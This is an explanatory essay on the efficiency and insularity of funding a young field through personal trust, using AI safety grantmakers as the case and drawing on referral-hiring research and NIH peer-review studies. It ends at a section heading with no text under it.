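# Efficiency and insularity when young research fields are funded through personal trust

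## How is a young research field funded through personal trust?

Funding through personal trust means giving research money to people the funder knows, or to people recommended by someone the funder knows. New research fields are often funded this way because a few donors pay for most of the work and many people in the field have met each other. People who judge one another through direct acquaintance, or by the word of someone they know, form a trust network. Defenders of the practice say it finds promising people quickly and cheaply. Critics say it leads to insularity, a group's tendency to draw its people, ideas and criticism from within itself.

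AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, is a useful case because its funders and grantees argue publicly about funding based on personal trust. Much of its early money came from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. A grantmaker is anyone who investigates and recommends grants, whether or not the money is their own. Vetting means assessing whether an applicant and their plan deserve the money.

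### One grant, two routes

Ana, an imaginary researcher, finished a physics doctorate two years ago and wants $60,000 to spend six months on a new way of testing language models. She has published nothing on the subject.

One way to get funding starts with a referral, a recommendation from someone the grantmaker already trusts. Ana, whom the grantmaker has never heard of, describes her plan to a former colleague who worked with her for a year. The colleague knows things about her that aren't in any document, such as whether she finishes what she starts and whether her results hold up when someone else reruns them.

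The colleague then writes the grantmaker a few lines. The grantmaker learns more from them than a stranger would, because the grantmaker remembers how the colleague's earlier recommendations turned out and can discount the enthusiasm accordingly. Ana probably never learns what the message said. The grantmaker talks to her for an hour, forms a view of the plan and perhaps asks a second acquaintance, whose opinion is weaker evidence than it seems if it also comes from the colleague.

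Then someone has to approve the grant. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant from the organisation, the largest funder in the field, now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so his case shows how quickly a grant can be approved but is weak evidence that trust can stand in for a public record. In Ana's case, the approver knows the grantmaker, the grantmaker knows the colleague, and only the colleague has seen Ana work. None of them knows about the equally good researcher whom no one mentioned.

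The other route is an open call, or request for proposals, which publicly invites applications and states how they will be judged. Ana can learn the criteria and dates before anyone at the funder knows her. *The Alignment Project* (2025), the guidance for a call by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives one such schedule. The call opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. AISI planned to tell applicants by 17 September whether their short expression of interest had passed. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with a "Research Sponsor", and AISI aimed to decide three to five weeks after that. The process takes 14 to 16 weeks from opening to decision.

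The first-stage assessors have Ana's plan, her CV and whatever she has published. They don't know how she behaves when an experiment fails, and they don't know her referees well enough to judge how much a glowing letter means. If they reject her, she may not find out why. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which also used two stages for its *Research Grants 2025* call, promised detailed feedback to applicants who passed the first stage but expected to have no capacity to give any to those who failed it. But the funder ends up with a list of everyone who applied, which a grantmaker who works from referrals doesn't have. It can use the list to count the rejected, compare them with the successful, and check years later whether it chose well.

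Real programmes mix personal trust with assessment by strangers. AISI's assessors don't know the applicants at first, but a sponsor then spends a month with each one who is shortlisted. Funds with an open application form may also ask for references, and a reference from someone the fund's managers know will tend to count for more.

### Why a young field leans on referrals

Field maturity is the extent to which people can judge a field's work by shared standards, without knowing the person who did it. In a mature field, an assessor who has never met an applicant can look at the journals she has published in, her degree, her citations and her earlier grants, each of which reflects the judgement of many other strangers. A young field has few journals of its own and no standard degree, and nobody has a long track record in it. Many applicants also come from other fields. AISI wrote its call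 partly for researchers who "may have never considered this topic before", and whose credentials can be excellent but in a different subject. Because these records give an assessor so little information, a former colleague's knowledge of the applicant is worth relatively more.

People competent to judge applications are also scarce, and they tend to be the applicants' colleagues. The outgoing head of one AI safety fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that full-time grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply unless they bring many years of earlier experience. His fund therefore relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. This is a sensible way to get expertise, but it means that evaluators and applicants often belong to the same small group.

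Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, adds a reason why donors rely on personal trust. Applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, and information about them is scattered across the internet, so many donors leave the evaluation to relatives or old friends. He thinks the resulting foundations often drift from what the donor wanted and rarely attract excellent evaluators. Habryka had something to gain from this diagnosis, since he was launching a platform that offers donors an alternative, but the problem is real for anyone with money and no expertise.

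Grantmakers can use personal knowledge to find grants that no application would have produced. In October 2023 Joel Becker, who had a small budget to give away, learned that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for even a modest amount of support. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. This account comes from Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post that highlights the programme's successes, so it shows that the method can find such people but not how often it does. Manifund also concedes in the post that any one grantmaker is limited by their network, location and expertise.

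### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Some grants are renewals or begin with outside proposals. Others come from active grantmaking, in which staff seek people out and propose projects to them. One of its grantmakers described the steps in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) as identifying a gap in the field, headhunting a founder who could fill it, and helping that founder get started. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to make room for it.

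The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. Anyone with a suitable organisation behind them can apply, but an application is guaranteed a place in a round only if it has a small advance grant from a "Speculator", a trusted individual chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. According to SFF, over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. That figure leaves out applications SFF did not evaluate, so it does not give the odds for a newcomer who applies.

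The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave small grants, many of them to individuals, and people could apply at any time without an introduction. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing it. The new fund that Lundin runs covers most of the same areas and also accepts applications from anyone.

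Austin Chen founded Manifund in 2023. It is best known for regranting, in which it gives several individuals their own budgets to award as they see fit. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

### The 2022 dispute

*EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, clearly states the charge of insularity. Its author took a job at BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, before he considered himself part of the EA community. He cautioned that he held his views weakly and based them mostly on experience in the part of EA that works on existential risk.

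He offered three pieces of evidence. First, many large donors did not accept general applications. Open Philanthropy, for example, said it expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking". Second, a small group of funders supplied most of the money. Third, grantmakers and grantees had an unusual number of personal ties. For comparison, he asked how many physicists share a group house with the person who evaluates their grants at the National Science Foundation.

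These claims differ a good deal in strength. Readers could check the one about applications, and he corrected the post after a grant manager at one of the funders on his list replied that it took general applications and wanted more of them. He also listed several funders, including SFF, that had open forms. He had data on the small group of funders for EA but not for other fields, so he could not support the comparison. He had no source for the claim about personal ties and no way of measuring them, though he thought the point obvious. The comparison with a physicist sets a small young community against one of the most mature sciences, and another field of the same age would be a fairer comparison.

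His list of harms was longer:

- Reliance on connections ties the project of doing good to one particular community, so that people who dislike the community's style, or leave it, may give up on the project as well.
- It discourages criticism.
- It adds to a lack of diversity in language, geography, ethnicity and skills.
- It prepares the community badly for growth, since at some size personal connections can no longer cover most of the people in it.
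- It exposes everyone to people who would abuse trust.
- It damages the community's reputation, because outsiders see a group in which they know nobody.

He was most confident that some level of reliance on connections is harmful and that these are some of the harms. He wrote, "I don't know exactly where that level is", and did not claim that the community had passed it. Almost anyone, including those who defend referrals, could accept that too much reliance on connections is bad. The sides disagree about how much is too much, which he did not measure in his post. He also thought personal connections were valuable and wanted people to keep using them, only somewhat less.

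A commenter named Stefan agreed that EA relies heavily on connections but saw this more favorably, because connections allow fast, low-cost decisions and help in finding good projects. The author accepted these benefits but answered that the drawbacks might outweigh them at some level of use. Neither had estimated how the benefits and drawbacks compare.

Another commenter, David, questioned the comparison with other communities. In his experience, most large philanthropy depends more on inside connections than EA does. He said that academic funders look for qualifications from elite institutions and training, often implicit, in how to write for the people who evaluate proposals, whereas a useful post on the EA Forum was often enough to get a newcomer noticed. He acknowledged that he was generalising from his own dealings with funders. Since credential systems also shut people out, critics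 of trust networks need to show that these networks lose more good researchers than credential systems do. A stranger can at least find out which credentials are required and work towards them, though this may take ten years.

In a third exchange, a commenter named Chris worried that hiring beyond the community would bring in people who did not share its aims. The author replied that personal connection is not the same as shared values, though people use it as a sign of them. If the author is right, a funder could in principle look for better signs of commitment, such as unpaid work an applicant has already done, and rely less on who knows whom.

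### Three charges, and two ways for a field to be closed

The post, like much of the argument since, runs together three complaints that can be true or false independently.

The complaint about access is that a researcher who knows the grantmaker has a better chance than an equally good outsider with an equally good plan. One person who replied to the post had applied to a programme that preferred references from people its head organiser knew. The applicant was rejected twice and couldn't tell whether the reference was the reason. Testing the complaint would require comparing connected and unconnected applicants of the same quality, which is difficult when assessors disagree about quality.

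Ideas can become entrenched when grantmakers fund people whose views seem sensible to them and some of those people become the referees and evaluators of the next round. This could happen even if every outsider got a fair hearing, provided that the evaluators all found the same things plausible. But evaluators chosen out of personal respect can also fund varied ideas. Habryka describes Tallinn's method as recruiting people he respects, who have quite different views of the world, and giving them wide latitude. The grants have ranged from longevity research to advocacy for the legal rights of rivers.

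The complaint about dissent concerns insiders who have funding and are listened to, but who keep their objections to themselves because the person they would criticise is a friend or will decide on their next grant. The 2022 post made two observations: it is harder to notice what is wrong with the views of people one likes, and harder to say it. Only the second is about withheld dissent, since someone who sees no problem has no objection to withhold. The first belongs with entrenchment. As evidence for the second, the post cited NegativeNuno, a Forum account whose owner had created a separate persona for harsh criticism.

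A change that addresses one complaint may not address another. For example, an open call judged by strangers improves access, but a grantee who depends on the same funder for renewal still has as much reason to stay quiet.

Critics also tend to confuse tightly connected fields with fields that have few funders. Network density is the share of possible ties between members that exist. Twenty people make 190 possible pairs, so if 95 pairs know each other, the density is one half. Funder concentration is the share of a field's money that its largest funders control. A discipline would have high concentration and low density if one government agency paid for nearly all the work and most members were strangers. A field funded by fifty donors who all knew each other socially would have low concentration and high density.

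Concentration is easier to estimate in AI safety. Based on figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the listed money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026, as other large donors arrive. These shares are rough because many of the bulletin's entries are best guesses and some money appears twice.

Density is harder to establish, but the available evidence suggests considerable overlap among the people who make funding decisions. Habryka was one of the LTFF's managers in 2021, and he, Bergal and colleagues stated in their report *July 2021* that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz as evaluators. Both are also evaluators for Habryka's Lightcone Commons in 2026, along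 with Habryka himself and the last head of the LTFF. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF are all funding the first round of Lightcone Commons. A new donor who joins such a platform and defers to its evaluators makes the field's money less concentrated, but the same people still judge the applications.

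## What does funding people you know save?

Alex Altair, an independent AI safety researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that a stranger's application meant extra work, but with someone he already knew "it's just so much easier". "Easier" covers several savings, and a funder can get some of them without knowing the applicant.

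The saving that depends most on knowing people is the time it would take to learn private information about someone's character and ability, such as what Ana's former colleague knows about her. A stranger would have to work with Ana for a year to learn as much, but a grantmaker who trusts the colleague needs only a phone call.

Funding people you know can also cut paperwork. An applicant writing for strangers has to explain who she is, why the problem matters and why she might be the one to solve it. People who know her may need only a page about the plan. Most of the time saved is the applicants', including those who are rejected, so it rarely appears in a funder's accounts. Decisions also come faster, because there is less to write and read and nobody has to wait for a deadline or a panel.

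Grantmakers who know applicants personally are also more willing to back people without credentials. An assessor who must justify a choice to a committee is safer choosing the applicant with the better CV, since few people will blame the assessor if that applicant fails. A grantmaker with first-hand knowledge of an applicant can cite that knowledge instead, and so can back someone who has published nothing.

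Reputation can partly replace contracts and monitoring. A grantee who wastes the money will keep meeting the people who gave it and may need their help again. The colleague who recommended her also loses standing, which is a reason to recommend carefully. This works only among people who expect to deal with each other in the future.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the strangers who might apply to a fund are strong candidates, compared with 30 percent of the people its contacts refer. Vetting each person costs $1,000. A strong candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing, and a weak one has a 10 percent chance.

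| | 1,000 strangers | 1,000 referred candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates in the pool | 50 | 300 |
| Strong candidates who pass | 40 | 240 |
| Weak candidates who pass | 95 | 70 |
| Share of those passing who are strong | 30% | 77% |
| Vetting cost per strong candidate found | $25,000 | about $4,200 |

The vetting is equally accurate in both columns, and only the pools differ. The pool of strangers contains so many weak candidates that a 10 percent error rate lets through 95 of them, more than there are strong candidates in the pool.

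In general, if vetting costs *c* per person and passes a share *s* of strong candidates, and a share *p* of the pool is strong, then each strong candidate found costs *c*/(*p* × *s*). The sixfold saving is just 30 percent divided by 5 percent. If only 10 percent of the people referred by the fund's contacts were strong, each strong candidate found would cost $12,500, and fewer than half of those who passed would be strong.

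Vetting usually costs less than the grants themselves. If everyone who passes receives $60,000, the amount Ana wanted, the fund spends about $228,000 in total for each strong stranger it backs and about $82,000 for each strong referred candidate. The ratio falls from six to less than three, and most of the saving now comes from making fewer bad grants.

The example assumes the grantmaker is equally strict with both groups. If the grantmaker were more lenient with familiar people and approved 30 percent of the weak referred candidates, only 53 percent of the approved referred candidates would be strong.

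It also leaves out strong candidates whom the fund never vets. Suppose the fund's contacts can refer 200 people, and another 2,000 strangers would apply if invited. There are 60 strong candidates among the 200 and 100 among the 2,000. A fund that vets only the 200 spends $200,000 and finds 48 strong candidates, so it can truthfully report a low cost of about $4,200 each, but it never sees the 100 strong strangers. The fund can't use the $4,200 figure to decide whether to vet the strangers as well. That depends on whether another strong researcher is worth $228,000, which includes the cost of the weak candidates who would get through.

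### Do people refer better candidates?

The example assumes that referred candidates are much stronger on average. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, tested whether people can pick out able acquaintances and whether they choose to. The researchers recruited 561 men door to door in Kolkata, India, to solve puzzles by arranging coloured swatches according to logical rules. Each man earned 135 rupees, more than the group's median daily income. They then offered him a further payment to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the task.

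They set the terms of this second payment at random. Some men would get a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others would get 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50, depending on how well the person they brought performed. To keep men from promising their friends a share of the bonus for trying harder, the researchers told each pair, before the friend started, that they would pay the full bonus whatever the friend scored. Any effect on scores would then come from the choice of friend.

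Beaman and Magruder describe that choice with a simple model. A man must choose between an apparently able friend and a less able one whom he would rather help, perhaps because the friend is a relative who would return the favour. He picks the abler one if

*P* > (σ₂ − σ₁) / (2β − 1)

where *P* is the bonus for bringing someone able, σ₂ − σ₁ is how much more he gains personally from helping the less able friend, and β is the probability that he judges a friend's ability correctly. If the favour is worth 20 rupees and he is right 75 percent of the time, the bonus has to exceed 40 rupees. If he is right 90 percent of the time, anything above 25 will do. If he can only guess, β is one half, the denominator is zero and no bonus is large enough.

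In the experiment, 72 percent of the men came back with someone. Among men on fixed fees, 13 percent brought a coworker. Men with the larger performance bonus were about 8 percentage points more likely to do so. They were also about 7 points less likely to bring a relative, though the evidence for that change is weaker. The bonus therefore affected whom the men brought, but on average those people scored no better.

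Only the men who had solved the puzzles well brought better people, and only when they could earn the larger bonus. Under that bonus, a man who scored one standard deviation higher brought someone who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Under fixed fees, the relationship was close to zero. Only high scorers could predict how well their friends would do, although Beaman and Magruder could not rule out that low scorers knew fewer able people. The high scorers' advantage persisted after the researchers accounted for the friends' age, education, occupation, income and results on two cognitive tests, so these men apparently knew something that an employer would have struggled to find on a CV.

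This is good evidence that private information exists, but referrals draw on it only when the recommender is good at the work and has an incentive that outweighs friendship. Grantmakers don't usually pay for recommendations, so the recommender's standing with them has to provide the incentive that the bonus provided in Kolkata. The experiment offered a one-off job, so it could not test whether standing is enough, and it isn't always. Beaman and Magruder cite a study by Fafchamps and Moradi, who argued that referrals lowered the quality of recruits to the British colonial army in Ghana because referees exploited the system. Puzzles also give a clear result within minutes, whereas competent people can disagree for years about whether research is any good.

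Data on hiring in ordinary workplaces help to check how large the benefit is. *The Value of Hiring Through Employee Referrals* (Burks et al., 2015) compared referred and non-referred workers at nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, although the two groups had similar skills. Once hired, referred workers were about as productive as the others on most measures, but they were much less likely to quit. They also had fewer accidents in trucking and produced more patents in high technology.

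If the invented figures of 77 and 30 percent held in these firms, referred workers should have been clearly more productive, and mostly they weren't. The patent result is the closest to research and the most encouraging for defenders of referrals. Large firms also have established ways of assessing strangers, so a referral may add more in a young field that lacks them. But Burks and colleagues compared workers the firms had already hired, and did not assign referrals at random, so their results can't show how much of any difference the referral caused.

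Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some of a grocery chain's stores to introduce employee referral programmes, which reduced staff attrition by 15 percent. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the effect came from workers nobody had referred, who also stayed longer in stores with a programme. The best-supported explanation is that staff value having a say in hiring. If so, much of the benefit has little to do with choosing better people, and it might not carry over to grantmaking, where grantees don't usually share a workplace with the people who recommended them. Larger referral bonuses brought in more referrals but of lower quality, which is a risk for any funder considering paying for recommendations.

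Referrals miss some groups of strong candidates more than others. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder studied a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi and found that men referred few women, even though they could name qualified women when the researchers asked for them. People in a network therefore already know some of the strong candidates they don't refer, and a grantmaker could find those candidates by asking a different question.

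### Paperwork and speed

The best-known estimate of how much time formal applications take comes from Australia. In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) surveyed 285 researchers who had applied for project grants from the National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. New proposals took an average of 38 working days, and all proposals averaged 34, according to Lab Online's *Grant writing, a waste of time?*. Resubmitting an earlier proposal took 28 days, according to a letter to *Nature* by three of the team, quoted in the blog post *Grantseeking* (2013).

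For the 3,727 proposals the scheme received that year, this comes to about 550 working years, or 66 million Australian dollars in salaries. Since only about one proposal in five succeeded, researchers spent roughly 165 working days writing for every grant awarded. Lab Online's *Time to rework the funding cycle?* points out that the salary figure omits administrative support, peer review and the strain on applicants. In *The impact of funding deadlines on personal workloads, stress and family relationships*, Herbert, Coveney and colleagues surveyed 215 applicants. Of these, 97 percent said the proposal took priority over all their other work, and 93 percent said the workload made them stressed.

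Funding someone through personal trust saves the difference in time between a conversation and the shortest form that would let a funder judge a stranger fairly. For a small grant, that may be a day or two of the applicant's time. A referral would save much more if an hour's conversation replaced the 38 days of writing in the Australian figures, but those figures describe one elaborate scheme in a mature science, and a young field can run an open call without copying it. AISI, for example, required a full application only from people on its shortlist. Some of the 38 days also presumably went into research planning that the applicants would have had to do anyway.

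Funders can also decide quickly without knowing the applicants. Fast Grants, one of the fastest funding programmes of recent years, accepted applications from strangers. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, helped launch it in April 2020 to pay for research on COVID-19. It used a short form and promised decisions within 48 hours. Coefficient Giving took 12 days over its grant for Tsimerman's institute, though that grant was far larger. AISI's schedule of 14 to 16 weeks is slow by the standard of Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very slow for work on frontier AI.

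Fast Grants could move quickly because it asked applicants for little and had reviewers ready. It could ask for little because it was aimed at academic scientists who were already working on the virus, and their universities had done some of the vetting. A programme on that model might have turned Ana away in two days, because she has no university post and is new to her subject.

### Backing people without credentials

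Personal trust should have its clearest advantage over credentials in cases like Ana's. AI safety funders like to cite the example of MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says the organisation made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what later became MATS. It was then a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff.

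MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. According to Transformer, applications grew roughly twentyfold over three years. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. An assessor in 2019 who looked for staff, a track record and publications would have found very little, so the grant is fair evidence that funders should sometimes back such projects.

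We can't tell from the MATS grant how often such grants succeed, because Berger picked it knowing how it had turned out. Estimating the success rate would require a list of all the similar grants from around 2019, including those for projects that no longer exist. If MATS was one of ten such grants of the same size, finding it cost $2.5 million, and if it was one of a hundred, $25 million. Either might be a bargain, and Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 for "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. But even a funder with average judgement would eventually fund a success like MATS if it made many grants.

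The evidence also doesn't show what would have happened without the grant or without the programme. Someone else might have paid for the summer programme, or the students might have run it more cheaply, in which case the grant achieved less than the later growth of MATS suggests. The 80 percent figure may likewise overstate the programme's effect, since a programme that rejects more than nine applicants in ten will admit many people who were likely to enter the field anyway. The success of a grant to unproven students is also not in itself evidence for referrals, because a funder with an open application form who was willing to take risks could have made the same grant. Crediting personal trust would require evidence that the grant depended on someone's knowledge of those particular students.

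### Is vetting the bottleneck?

Referrals make vetting more efficient, which matters most when grantmakers are short of time. With the numbers in the worked example, a grantmaker who can assess 200 people a year will find 48 strong candidates among referred people and only 8 among strangers. But a grantmaker who has assessed everyone in the network and still has time left can vet strangers without taking time away from referred candidates.

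*EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), a post on the EA Forum, argued that grantmakers were short of time. Effective altruism had billions of dollars and plenty of talented people who couldn't find work in it, and the post estimated that at least 10 to 20 new organisations could have used the money to employ them. Grantmakers might have thought these organisations weren't good enough, or they might have lacked the staff to find out and so funded established groups instead. The author suspected a combination of the two, and thought that expanding vetting would let funders back more new organisations.

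The evidence was anecdotal. One grantmaking organisation rejected a start-up after an interview, explaining that it lacked the expertise to evaluate projects of that kind and so relied more on "the strength and quality of references". Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth put off its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and had still not replied by the time of the post. In both cases, a shortage of time or expertise made acquaintance more valuable.

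Denise Melchin, who managed a fund for projects that strengthen the EA community, replied with a counterexample. Her fund had found all its earlier grantees through its personal network and had just held its first application round. It received far fewer applications than she had expected, and she could have spent more time vetting them. She was reasonably confident that about half weren't good enough to fund. The fund supported roughly a quarter, and the remaining quarter seemed borderline, though looking further into those usually confirmed her first impression. She concluded that the fund needed more mentoring and active outreach rather than more vetting. A year later she said this was still true, with about 12 applications per round.

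Her reply undermines the claim that every fund was short of vetting time, but it also somewhat weakens the case for referrals. Under the invented error rates used above, a pass rate of one quarter would mean that about 21 percent of applicants were strong, much closer to the 30 percent assumed for referred candidates than to the 5 percent assumed for strangers. This calculation is only suggestive because it rests on a handful of applications and Melchin's own judgement of them. Still, people who apply to a small specialised fund have already selected themselves, so 5 percent may be far too low for them. The low number of applications may mean that there were few good projects, as Melchin believed after contacting people herself, or that people outside the network didn't realise that a fund which had always found its own grantees would consider them.

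Claire Zabel, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the post pointed in roughly the right direction, but that vetting wasn't precisely the bottleneck. She wrote that funders had already made many of the easy grants and that each further one took more effort. Sometimes the effort went into vetting, because the case was confusing or the grantmakers didn't know the people. Other times it went into advising an inexperienced team, steering a project towards the funder's goals, or finding a project at all. She wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors, and thought that lowering the bar for grants would be bad for the world. A referral helps with only part of this work. A grantmaker who already knows a founder can skip some of the checks, but the founder may still need months of advice.

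Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the shortage was of senior experts. Grantmakers often had to consult experts about a proposal, and the few senior people whose opinion could settle the matter were busy with other work. Another commenter doubted that so much expertise was needed, because venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in and many EA funders already relied on things like the strength of the founding team. This weakens the case for waiting for experts, but judging a team quickly is also the part of vetting where personal acquaintance matters most.

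In AI safety, grantmakers' time appears to have been scarce in 2026. Someone who had just left a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving guessed, with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. This person had regularly seen plausibly good enough proposals wait too long or get rejected because the organisation had too few people to evaluate them. The account is first-hand, though this person was urging others to become grantmakers. They also said that bright young applicants for these jobs were easy to find, but people with the experience to manage others and set strategy were not. Organisations were also slow to hand over authority, because a busy manager can't quickly check a grantmaker's judgement. While the shortage lasts, referrals let existing grantmakers make more good grants in the time they have. Each grantmaker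 an organisation adds gives it more time to evaluate strangers too.

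## Do evaluators judge people they know better, or only more kindly?

Suppose a grantmaker funds 40 percent of the acquaintances who apply and 30 percent of the strangers. The grantmaker may be favouring acquaintances, or may understand their work better and so feel surer about backing the good projects. The acquaintances may also have better projects. Any of these could produce the same gap, so we can't tell from the success rates which explanation is right.

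Someone who also knows how good the projects were can learn more. In this table of invented numbers, half the strangers and half the acquaintances have strong projects.

| | Strangers | Acquaintances, if the grantmaker has better information | Acquaintances, if the grantmaker favours them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak projects that get funded | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Strong projects that get funded | 45% | 70% | 55% |
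| All projects that get funded | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of funded projects that are strong | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Better information widens the gap between strong and weak projects from 30 points to 60. Favouritism adds ten points to both, which does not change the gap. A real grantmaker may well both know more about the people they know and favour them.

Comparing only funded acquaintances with funded strangers, as in the last row, fails if the acquaintances were a stronger group from the start. If 80 percent of all the acquaintances had strong projects, about 90 percent of the funded ones would be strong even under pure favouritism, and the grantmaker would look well informed. A good study therefore also needs some measure of the rejected projects, or a kind of tie unrelated to quality.

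It is also hard to judge funding decisions by their results, because funding itself helps people get more done. *Does peer review choose the best science?* avoids this problem by comparing funded grants only with each other, using 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. The economist Li (2015), in *How Effective is Peer Review?*, reported that among similar applicants, a review score one standard deviation better predicted about 16 percent more citations. Reviewers can apparently see something in a proposal that isn't in the applicant's record. But comparing only funded grants can't show whether reviewers turned down good applicants they didn't know.

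### Close expertise at the NIH

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) did include rejected applications and is the most informative study on this question. It examines the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, where committees of working scientists score applications. Li asked whether these scientists judge work close to their own more accurately, more generously, or both.

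She starts with a simple model. A reviewer gets an impression of a project's quality, which is clearer when the project is in the reviewer's own area. The committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is higher than *U*, the value of the best other use of the money. The reviewer gains something extra, *B*, if a project in their own area gets funded. So the reviewer recommends such a project when

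E(*Q* | impression) > *U* − *B*

where *Q* is the project's true quality. If *B* is small, the committee should still listen, because it gets useful information along with some bad recommendations. Above a certain level of *B*, the committee does better to ignore the reviewer's advice about related projects altogether.

To measure the two effects, Li estimates an equation that in outline is

*D* = α₀ + α₁*Q* + α₂*R* + α₃*RQ*

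*D* is whether the committee funds the project and *R* is whether the applicant's work is related to a reviewer's. Bias appears in α₂, the extra chance that related applicants have whatever their quality. Expertise appears in α₃, which measures how much more closely decisions about related applicants follow quality. In the favouritism column of the table, α₂ is ten points and α₃ is zero. In the information column, α₃ is 30 points. (Li's full equation also adjusts for how selective each committee is.)

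*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of the same paper, gives the details, though its figures may differ a little from the published ones. It covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the NIH's main type of research grant. Applicants for this grant have to do so much of the research in advance that they often publish it even if they don't get the money. Li therefore measured the quality of an application by counting citations to the applicant's articles that matched the proposal's title and came out within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. As a check, she compared funded and unfunded applications with the same score, which exist because some NIH institutes have more money than others. The funded ones did no better on her measure, so the grants don't seem to have inflated it.

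Li treated an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison would confuse being related with being good. To avoid this, she distinguished between permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms and usually assess eight to ten applications at a meeting, and temporary members, who assess one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times, but the permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, and tested whether they did better when more of those reviewers were permanent members.

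Most of the apparent advantage of being connected came from being a better applicant. In the raw data, each permanent member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding, when the average chance was 21.4 percent. The difference fell to 1.5 points when Li compared applicants with similar records, and to 0.7 points, about a fifth of the raw figure, when she also held constant the total number of reviewers who had cited them.

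Li attributes about 0.5 points to bias. But committees were also better at recognising quality in related applicants. An extra 100 citations raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.67 points if no permanent member was related to them, and by 1.09 points if one was.

Li then simulated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants related to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 applications would have had a different outcome, and 4.5 percent fewer related applicants would have been funded. The funded research would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications, because losing the members' expertise would have lowered output slightly more than removing their bias raised it. In the published article, Li says that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, a suitably modest claim for an effect of this size.

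The differences between committees were much larger. In the median committee, an application one standard deviation better had a 6.3 percent higher chance of funding, compared with 13.3 percent at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funded, even after Li corrected for luck. She suggests that some of these committees may have favoured something else, such as new investigators. Ignoring the ties would have lowered the median from 6.3 to 4.7 percent. An NIH applicant therefore had more reason to care about which committee read the proposal than about whether a member worked in the same area.

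Li's simulation also takes the applicants as given. She told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she adds that a student from a minority or a rural institution may see a "clubby" field and never enter it. These people don't appear among the 93,558 applications, so bias could do more harm than she estimates, enough to reverse the result.

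The biggest limit of Li's study for our purposes is that it mostly excludes close personal ties. NIH rules barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it, so Li mainly measured what happens when reviewers know the applicant's work but aren't close to the applicant. Her result supports letting specialists assess work in their own specialty, but not letting people assess their friends.

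### Specialists who don't know whose work they are reading

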